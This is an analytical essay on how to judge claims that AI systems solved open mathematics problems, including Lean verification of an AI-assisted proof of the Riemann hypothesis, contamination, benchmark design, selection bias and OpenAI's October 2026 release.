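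Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 or so theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's release of October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38, or 13%, whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Buzzard called that corollary "already an impressive achievement". A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code would have thought the check covered more than it did.

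The comparison gets harder when the statement depends on many new definitions. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement uses about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that the code proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because an error in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it is a poor argument when an error could make the theorem trivially true.

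### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The case for saying so without a qualifier rests on the answers to Buzzard's questions, which people provided within about a day of the November 20 release.

The formal statement is short. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The statement is that if the function equals zero at any number other than 1 or −2, −4, −6 and so on, then that number's real part is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded only because the function has no finite value there. This is how mathematicians ordinarily state the hypothesis. The formal statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, rather than from Alpöge or Claude, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it sixteen months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.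 The theorem therefore needed no new definitions that only its authors had seen, unlike the classification of finite simple groups.

The code runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but a sceptic doesn't have to read most of it. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray points out that two of the files contain the whole claim and the rest supply the argument. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. To check that it proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file that stated the theorem using only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that file with what Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match. Several kernels then accepted the proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The Lean and Mathlib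 communities report all this in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification they issued on November 21.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had published partial results the evening before in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), which listed the checks that had passed and the ones still running. An independent kernel called nanoda had taken 28 minutes to check the proof, and con-leche a little over three. His table records that older versions of con-leche and con-ron "declined" the proof, which an outsider could easily mistake for a rejection. Sutherland explains that those versions could not process one kind of definition that the proof uses, and that the current version of con-leche can.

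Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself using the files Alpöge had posted. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports that every file compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. He published his scripts and a dated log so that others could repeat the checks. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein finished checking that version the next day, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

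The shorter version also helps with a complaint about the code's quality. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge had conceded on X that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Untidy code makes a proof unpleasant to study but no less valid, because the kernel checks every step the theorem depends on, and unused material doesn't affect the result.

A proof that people can read is not necessarily more reliable. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

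The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The delay follows from those rules and does not indicate doubt about the proof.

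### Nielsen's refutation

Jennifer Nielsen, the online critic who continued to deny the result, describes herself as a graduate student in physics. On the day of the release, she said she had found a potentially fatal flaw. On November 23 she wrote that "the code is deciphered and it does not prove Riemann" and linked to a paper of her own. Singal found that one of her early posts alone had been reposted by accounts with about 170,000 to 264,000 followers.

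Nielsen's objection would hold only if the formal statement differed from the Riemann hypothesis, the proof relied on an extra assumption, or the kernels had accepted an invalid step. It was reasonable to suspect any of these on November 20. By the time she posted on November 23, the comparison programs had matched the statement to Mathlib's, the printed list of axioms had shown nothing beyond the standard three, and several separately written kernels had accepted the proof. "Deciphering" the argument in the other 175,185 files could not change those findings.

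A non-specialist could have seen this by asking which of Buzzard's questions Nielsen was answering differently, and whether anyone else could confirm her answer. A real flaw of this kind would be easy to show, because she could have named the extra axiom or the incorrect line of the statement, and anyone with the files could have looked. Many people had the files and the skill, and none of those who ran the checks found such a flaw.

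There were other warning signs. Nielsen announced the flaw while experts were still waiting for the code to compile. She says on her website that she has addressed both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The University of Kansas told Singal that she left its physics doctoral programme in 2017, although her résumé lists her as a current doctoral student there. But facts about a critic are weaker evidence than facts about the proof, and Singal notes that another of her short papers seems to make a legitimate point about an error in somebody else's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Her record was a good reason to wait for confirmation before sharing her claim.

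Even critics with a low opinion of AI companies did not necessarily agree with Nielsen about the mathematics. Gary Marcus, one of the best-known academic sceptics of AI, helped to spread her claims, according to Singal. But on November 22 Marcus (2026) had written in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge appeared to have proved the hypothesis, and called the news "truly, genuinely amazing". His objections there concern the human guidance Claude received and what the result implies.

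Another complaint was that nobody could check the proof. Angela Collier, an astrophysicist with a large online audience, posted a parody on November 22 in which someone claims credit for a 250,000-page solution that "you cannot check". The figure came from Alpöge, who later said it was a joke, and it referred to a written explanation, not the code. sunshowers (2026) answered in *When science communicators spread misinformation* that formal systems exist precisely to separate whether a statement is valid from whether anyone understands it. By then, people had been checking the proof in public for days. Following Sutherland's instructions requires a machine with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most home computers have but ordinary for a university.

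### Whether somebody had already solved the problem

No program can certify that a result is new. People have to search the literature, and a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that turns up an earlier proof.

OpenAI's announcement about the Erdős problems in October 2025 went wrong at this point. Two mathematicians, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, had run the literature search with thousands of queries to GPT-5. Sellke wrote, accurately, that the ten problems "were listed as open". Kevin Weil, then a vice president at the company, changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that they had all been open for decades. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and the published papers were enough to show that he was right, without anyone examining the proofs.

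The episode still showed that GPT-5 could be useful for searching the literature. Days earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had praised the model's literature search for finding that another of the listed problems had been settled about twenty years before. Finding an old theorem under different terminology is hard, even for someone who knows these problems as well as Bloom does. Pointing out that the answers were already in the literature correctly rebuts the claim that GPT-5 discovered them, but it doesn't rebut a claim that the model is good at search.

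A harder case came from the same website in January 2026. Erdős problem 728 is about factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). The question is, roughly, whether a!b! can divide n!(a+b−n)! for infinitely many choices of a, b and n in which a+b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of the logarithm of n. The original wording was loose enough to allow trivial answers, so contributors to the site first had to work out what Erdős probably meant. Kevin Barreto then used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a Harmonic system that writes proofs in Lean, to produce a proof that the answer is yes.

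This time people searched the literature before celebrating. Terence Tao reported that, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in any existing paper, although the search had found similar results proved by similar methods. He described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt. It would have been wrong to reply that the problem had already been solved. The earlier papers would have made it easier to defend the claim that the model had applied a known kind of argument to a new question, though mathematicians also publish a great deal of work that fits this description.

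### Known answers and contamination

An old result can still be evidence of ability. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on logic. One of its proofs was neater than Whitehead and Russell's. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* reportedly rejected a paper that presented this proof and listed the program as an author, because the theorem was already known.

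The rejection was fair enough as a judgement about logic, since logicians did not need another proof of an elementary theorem. It would not have been a fair judgement of the program, because the Logic Theorist had not copied its proofs. Its programmers knew they had given it only axioms, rules and theorems it could build on, so it had to find the proofs itself.

A large language model's training text may include the answers to any published test problem, or close versions of them. This is called *contamination*. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He tried GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten problems published before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems make a small sample, and the recent ones may have been somewhat harder, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a wide gap by itself. The score on the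 older problems was therefore weak evidence of how well the model could program.

Contamination can also occur when a model has read the same problem in other words, or a paper that contains every idea the answer needs. The second possibility is central to a dispute about Google's AI co-scientist, a system announced in February 2025 in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread to many different species of bacteria. These pieces can help bacteria become more harmful or resist drugs, and his group had spent about a decade on the question. Within two days, the system's top suggestion was that the pieces take tails from a variety of viruses that infect bacteria. Penadés's group had reached that answer by experiment but had not yet published it. Surprised, he asked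 Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

New Scientist then reported that the system had more to work from than the question, including a 2023 paper by the same group that had already described how these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the tails could come only from viruses infecting the same cell. The new idea was that the DNA could also pick up tails from outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

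So the particular hypothesis was new, but its main ingredient was in material the system had read. The step was therefore smaller than the first headlines suggested, though Penadés's own group had taken years to make it, perhaps because they were attached to the assumption that stood in the way. Comparing two days with ten years is also unfair because much of the group's time went into experiments that showed the answer was true, whereas the AI system only had to suggest it.

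### Tests on unpublished problems

The most direct remedy for contamination is to use problems whose answers are unpublished, but it also matters who has seen them. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, was mostly unpublished, but in January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not verify that it had kept to the agreement, and Epoch AI began setting aside problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see.

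First Proof was an attempt to do better with real research questions. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including Andrew Blumberg, who later played down the Jacobian counterexample, and Martin Hairer, released ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had proved the answers but not published them, and they posted the proofs encrypted, to be unlocked about a week later. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system. An answer had to be a full proof of the kind a journal would accept, so experts had to read each one. The organisers said the set was not yet a proper benchmark, because ten questions were too few and they had no formal grading scheme.

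When the organisers tried publicly available models beforehand, the models answered confidently throughout but got only two of the ten right. OpenAI at first thought six of its internal model's proofs were likely to be correct, then withdrew one after experts found a problem, leaving five. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system answered six questions and declined to answer the other four. Most of the experts Google consulted judged all six correct, though they disagreed about one. Together, the two companies had plausible proofs for eight of the ten.

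OpenAI's five solutions are not directly comparable with Aletheia's six, because the amount of human help differed. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff suggested that the model retry some approaches, asked it to expand some proofs, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. Google obtained Aletheia's solutions without human intervention in the mathematics. The grading also differed, because each company relied partly on experts it had consulted itself.

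Even these questions had some contamination. A proof nearly identical to the answer to the ninth question already existed, and an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the answer to the first. The public models solved two questions, including the ninth, but no AI gave a convincing proof for the first. Contamination is a reason to discount a success on the affected question, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will solve it.

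The organisers planned a second round as a more formal benchmark, with the grading worked out beforehand. The February scores are of little use for arguing about what current systems can do, because they came three months before an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture and nine months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Navier–Stokes result and its sources

Unpublished work can also reach an AI system, or the people running it, in ways a literature search would not reveal. People suspected that this had happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

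The prize problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's agents showed that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official description of the problem, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman in 2000, allows such a force. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof with its announcement on September 8, 2026, and Hales includes the theorem in his list of formalised results. The argument since then has been about where the ideas came from.

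On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Resolving this dispute about conduct would not show what OpenAI's agents had been given to work with.

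The charge against the novelty of OpenAI's result is that it drew on unpublished work, which the company denies. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, referred more generally to allegations of plagiarism involving chats that were considered private. Two groups reaching similar results on the same day may look suspicious, but this also tends to happen when a problem is ready to be solved. Information certainly travelled in the other direction, as Alpöge has written that OpenAI's earlier work showed him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

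The Lean proof can't settle whether the agents found the central idea themselves, since a copied argument would pass as easily as an original one. It would help if someone both sides accept examined a dated record of the agents' prompts, the files they could open and their successive attempts. If the central idea came from Alpöge and Buckmaster, the result would still show that the agents had a considerable ability to turn an idea into a complete proof, but it would no longer be good evidence that they could find the idea. According to Understanding AI, the two mathematicians announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on November 20. That shows how far their own methods could go by November, but not what OpenAI's agents had seen in September.

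## Judging the claim that the problem was obscure or easy

After people have confirmed that a proof is correct and new, critics may still dismiss the problem as *obscure*, meaning that few people knew about it or worked on it, or as *easy*, meaning that a short or routine argument was enough to settle it. The two often go together, since an easy problem is most likely to stay open when hardly anyone tries it, but they call for different evidence. Many papers about a problem show that it wasn't obscure, but they don't prove that it was hard, because the people who wrote them may all have missed a short argument.

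If a critic calls a problem easy only because a machine solved it, no result could refute the claim. Evidence that the problem was easy has to come from something other than the machine's success, preferably from before it was solved.

### Why a problem's age shows little

Announcements of AI results tend to mention how long the problem had been open. In one week of July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, two people announced on X that a 30-year-old conjecture and a 153-year-old one were false. These ages would be impressive if mathematicians had worked on the problems throughout, but often they hadn't. Terence Tao has cautioned that the Erdős problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude and that nobody seriously tried many of them. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, agrees. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians had forgotten many of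 the problems AI solved until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

The website's own history supports this. Bloom launched it in 2023, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he changed the status of 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Language models were not yet much help with the mathematics. Some of the 111 had old solutions that somebody had found or verified, and people solved others once they could see them in one place. When a problem stays open for decades and is then solved within months of appearing on a popular list, neglect explains the delay better than difficulty does.

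A problem described as open may already have been solved, as Erdős Problem 333 shows. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof that he and Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed this was the first Erdős problem a model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

Google DeepMind measured the same thing on a larger scale. In January 2026 a team of 24 researchers led by the company described running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They reported new solutions to four of them, or 0.6%, and existing but forgotten solutions to nine more. Anyone who heard only that Gemini had dealt with 13 long-standing problems would have overestimated both the difficulty of the problems and the ability of the model.

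Fifty years is not very long for even a famous problem to stay open. In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it checked which had since been resolved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, 71% would still be open after fifty years. The data also fit an exponential curve closely, which implies that a conjecture's chance of being resolved in a given year is about 0.7%, whether it is ten years old or a hundred. If age were a good sign of difficulty, older open conjectures should be resolved less often than newer ones. The group warns that its sample probably has several biases, one of which is that it includes only conjectures people still remember.

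### Attempts, prizes and expert opinion

A record of serious attempts is much better evidence than age. The first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931 when he was 18, has a long record of them. Any two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have different sums, and Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. For a set of n numbers, the powers of two give a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is half of 2ⁿ. He conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Bohman later brought the fraction down to about 0.22, while Erdős and Moser proved that the largest number must be at least some constant times 2ⁿ/√n. The gap between these bounds left the conjecture open until a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed that it was false, because the fraction can be as small as you like.

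That problem was clearly not obscure. A critic could still call it easy, since the model succeeded in two of its four attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom put the computing cost of the cheaper success at only $405. Those facts support the claim that the problem was easy for this model, which is close to what the model's developers were already saying. To claim that it was easy in general, the critic also has to explain why the people who spent years improving the bounds did not find the argument.

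Counting attempts can mislead because mathematicians seldom publish their failures. A problem everybody considers hopeless may attract fewer papers than one where modest progress is possible, so a lack of papers can mean either that nobody cared or that nobody knew where to start.

The cash prizes Erdős offered are also a rough measure of difficulty. He offered $10 or $25 for some solutions and thousands for those he thought important or hard. He set the amounts long before AI could solve any of the problems, so AI results couldn't have influenced them. But they are one man's guesses, and he died in 1996. When Bloom chose the remaining problems he considered most interesting and difficult, he included many with no prize and left out some with large ones.

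An alternative is to ask experts. Epoch AI, which compiled the FrontierMath test, also maintains a list of unsolved problems contributed by professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, it sorts them into tiers of significance using mathematicians' opinions. One problem in the "breakthrough" tier, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, is to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that you can undo it by passing the string through itself once. Experts can consider things that a count of papers would miss. But they know their own fields best and disagree about the rest, and they can only guess how hard a problem is until somebody solves it.

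Experts' opinions of a problem's difficulty are worth more if they were expressed before it was solved, because people who have just read a solution find it hard to remember how the problem looked without one. A few such opinions are on record. After OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, the group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio of Heriot-Watt University named two further problems in an interview. Within days, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to one of them. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports this, and adds that OpenAI's October release probably solved eight of the ten problems he had most hoped to see settled in his career. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote that the release had left none of the main open problems he had mentioned in public untouched. That may include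 partial progress as well as solutions, but readers can check his lectures and papers to see which problems he meant.

### Counting how often papers mention a problem

The most systematic evidence about obscurity is *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis from early December that ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the previous six months, AI systems, or people with a lot of AI help, had solved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

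These numbers agree fairly well with the older estimate from Wikipedia, which was based on a different way of choosing well-known problems. Fewer than 32 resolutions in 34 years is less than one a year, and a half-life of 100 years would predict about 0.7 a year from a list of 100. The recent rate of 32 in half a year is far above both of these pre-AI rates.

So the general claim that AI solves only problems nobody has heard of is false. The ranking is less informative about difficulty. Fields that publish more produce more mentions, and many papers mention a famous conjecture in their first paragraph without working on it. Still, thousands of readers could have recognised a short solution, which is some indirect evidence that none was easy to find. A ranking like this should count only mentions from before the solutions appeared, because a newly solved problem attracts a burst of papers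 that would raise its rank.

djbinder also tested a more specific version of the "easy" claim. The two AI results that drew most attention between May and July 2026, on unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture, were both counterexamples. It was reasonable to suspect that AI was good at finding single cases that break a rule and poor at proving that a rule always holds. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, however, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had obtained over the past decade. The gap between a fifth and a quarter may be chance, but the suspicion predicted a large difference in the other direction.

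### A ranking made by AI models

Many accounts of the October release mention that it solved 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. That list, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), comes from language models that compare two problems at a time. A statistical model combines their verdicts into a ranking of 1,273 problems, and ProofAtlas publishes the first 500. Verdicts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models get a weight of 1.00, those from the Chinese GLM models 0.95, and those from DeepSeek's models 0.90. ProofAtlas calls these weights modelling choices and says that the ranking is not an expert consensus.

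The list's judges are AI models, some of them from the company whose results are in question, but they are unlikely to have favoured problems that an unreleased system was about to solve. A more serious limitation is that the criteria include a problem's fame, its centrality to its field and its practical impact, but not its difficulty. A place on the list is therefore reasonable evidence that a problem was not obscure, but not that it was hard. It is also uncertain which of the problems are still open. Separately dated notes on this cover only 148 of the 500 entries, and the problem 333 episode is a reason to take that gap seriously.

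### The failures that nobody reports

Suppose that 1,000 open problems include ten with short solutions that everyone has overlooked, and that a model can find only short solutions. Its developer runs it on all 1,000 and announces the successes. The headlines say that AI has solved ten problems that had been open for decades. They would say the same about a far stronger model that solved ten out of ten problems chosen by somebody else. Readers need to know the *denominator*, the number of problems attempted, to tell the two apart.

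Tao made this complaint in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote him as saying, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the amount of human guidance. Amateurs and undergraduates using publicly available models produced most of the new Erdős solutions in early 2026, and nobody knows how many problems they tried either.

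OpenAI did not say how many problems it had attempted to get its ten results of August 2026. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the company had also tried other problems without success, including the Millennium Prize Problems. Understanding AI guessed that the successes were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures attempted. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per problem. That figure also appears to leave out the failed attempts.

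Adamczewski and Bloom show how much failed attempts add to the cost of a solution. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, looking for those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each tried every conjecture once, with no human help and a budget of $300 per attempt, and had to submit their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, close to OpenAI's August figure. When Astra's 66 failed attempts are included, each solution cost about $10,000.

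The researchers also let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with a larger budget. It settled three more conjectures, including the one from 1931, for a total of five. It solved two of the five on every attempt (six of six and four of four), but it made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none of them. For this model at least, problems that Bloom thought looked similarly hard varied widely in difficulty, and only running the model showed which ones it could solve.

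A list fixed in advance is the best protection against selection, but the choice of list still matters. Bloom calls his selection a personal and subjective judgement, and seven of the 68 conjectures concern one of his favourite subjects, sets in which all sums of two members are different. Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores, because a model may have a correct argument and fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's other list avoids this by asking for answers that a program can check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. That excludes most of mathematics, and Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no answer of the required kind. By August, AI systems had solved three of the list's 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. That is 6% of the list, or between 7% and 10% of the problems that have such an answer.

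The number of problems reported solved also needs checking. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, and only four of those problems were unambiguously settled.

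A low success rate can still be a large advance if earlier systems did worse. In October 2024, news reports said that AI from Meta had solved a century-old problem about whether systems such as a swinging pendulum stay stable. The AI had found the required function for 10.1% of randomly generated cases. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* recounts that mathematicians were less impressed when they saw this figure. However, earlier algorithms had found the function in only 2.1% of cases.

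### OpenAI's release of October 2026

For the October 6 release, OpenAI did say that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. It published 722 papers, which it sorted into 372 families of results. A family can contain several papers about one discovery, so 372 is the better count of achievements. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 (about 234) and special cases for another 27% (about 100).

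OpenAI published work arising from 372 of the 4,000 problems (9.3%), and full solutions to 234 (about 5.9%). Neither figure is quite a success rate. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved minor problems that are missing from both figures. Any errors in the papers would lower the true rate.

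The rates also depend on how hard OpenAI tried. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The prompt's wording can matter too. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, and OpenAI told its model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". A failure under these conditions doesn't show that a problem is out of reach. The Riemann hypothesis was still open after the October release, and Alpöge and Claude proved it six weeks later.

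Outsiders can't examine the failures because OpenAI did not identify them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) makes this fair criticism. With a list of all 4,000 problems, mathematicians could see whether the model had done worse on those with a long record of attempts. They could also work out why the rate was so far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues report for an earlier OpenAI announcement. Harder problems would explain the drop, but so would several other things.

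Some of the papers contained mistakes. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three of them after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 papers, but the share with mistakes could be higher, since hardly anyone had had time to read papers that often run to more than 100 pages. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

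Sources disagree about how many of the results had a Lean proof. On October 7, 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) put the share at about six in ten families, or about 223. The next day Hindustan Times reported 127 problems, or 34%. Leech and colleagues gave 42% on October 10, or about 156, and allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* gave "about 300" on October 20. Much of the increase from 127 is probably real. OpenAI had promised to add Lean proofs as they became available, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, and Kevin Buzzard counted about 290 in November. The early figure of six in ten doesn't fit this increase. It may include families with Lean code for any part of the result, while the 42% refers to complete proofs of the main result. These counts can differ because,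 as Buzzard found, the code doesn't always state the paper's main theorem.

If a sceptic excluded every result that had no complete Lean proof on October 10, about 156 would remain, or 3.9% of the problems attempted. The number would be slightly lower without the few whose formal statements are weaker than those in the paper.

The results include 90 of the 500 well-known problems on the ProofAtlas list, which suggests that the problems weren't obscure. If all 500 were among the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, which the company hasn't said, the model produced results on 18% of them and about 8% of the rest. OpenAI's preference for publishing significant results would account for some of that difference, but a model that could solve only neglected problems should have done worse on the well-known ones.

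Specialists reacted as if the problems were hard. One result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros only from a region that gets thinner and thinner. Tim Santens, one of the contributors to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that for a human it would mean "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. This result was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing. The release also includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, the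 complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her.

Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. 机器之心 found only about 50, but it searched the abstracts for words such as "counterexample", which would miss any abstract phrased differently. By either count, most of the results are general proofs.

The table compares this release with the earlier runs that had a known denominator.

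| Run | Problems tried | Who chose them | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, January 2026 (Quanta Magazine) | 700 | Researchers, from those marked open on Bloom's site | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind agent, May 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 353 statements | Volunteers, by formalising them | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each (Adamczewski and Bloom) | 68 | Bloom, for interest and difficulty | 2 | 3% |
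| OpenAI internal model, October 2026 (Leech and colleagues) | About 4,000 | OpenAI | 372, of which 234 full solutions | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |

The shares rise from row to row, but the table understates the change between the first row and the third. Gemini attempted the whole range of Erdős problems, including easy ones, while GPT-6 Astra attempted only those that Bloom thought hardest and most interesting. The last row is the least comparable, since OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish.

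### Which objections survived

The critics had a good case in early 2026. In February, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that AI tools had helped to settle around 100 Erdős problems, at first by searching the literature, and that at least two of the solutions were original proofs. According to Quanta Magazine, these problems suited language models mainly because most of them belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models did better than in other fields. The problems also vary so much in difficulty that even a weak system could solve some of them. Bloom himself argued that they made a poor benchmark.

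He was right about most of those early results, and later events don't make them more important. But in his paper with Adamczewski, he names three exceptions: the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers, and he calls their solution by AI a watershed.

The point about fields has held up less well. OpenAI's October results cover 17 areas of mathematics, and only 31 of the 372 families are in number theory. Tao's forecast was also cautious. He told Live Science that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, and that a few of those it solved might be high-profile. Less than a year later, OpenAI had tried about 4,000, and its successes included far more than a few well-known problems.

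Selection remained a possible explanation for a while, since a company could look impressive by solving whichever famous problems happened to suit its model. As thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to explain that way because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as the sign of a very capable AI. Only a week before the proof appeared, forecasters expected one around 2035. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they were "pretty sure" that it needed a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

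The shortest proof of the hypothesis so far takes about 76,000 lines of Lean. Some of those lines may supply background that Lean's library lacks, and mathematicians will probably shorten the argument further, but nobody has yet found a simple proof. If the proof were only a page long, as the Jacobian counterexample was, critics could convincingly say that the hypothesis was easier than everyone thought.

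## Judging the claim that people could have done it, or did

Someone who accepts that a result is correct, new and hard may still say that this AI wasn't needed to get it. They may mean that people could have solved the problem with enough time, that an earlier model could have solved it, or that people supplied the important ideas. Records of what people tried, and how close they came, help show whether they could have solved it. Running older models on the same problem tests whether those models could have. To find out who had the ideas, you need the prompts, the model's output and the drafts in between.

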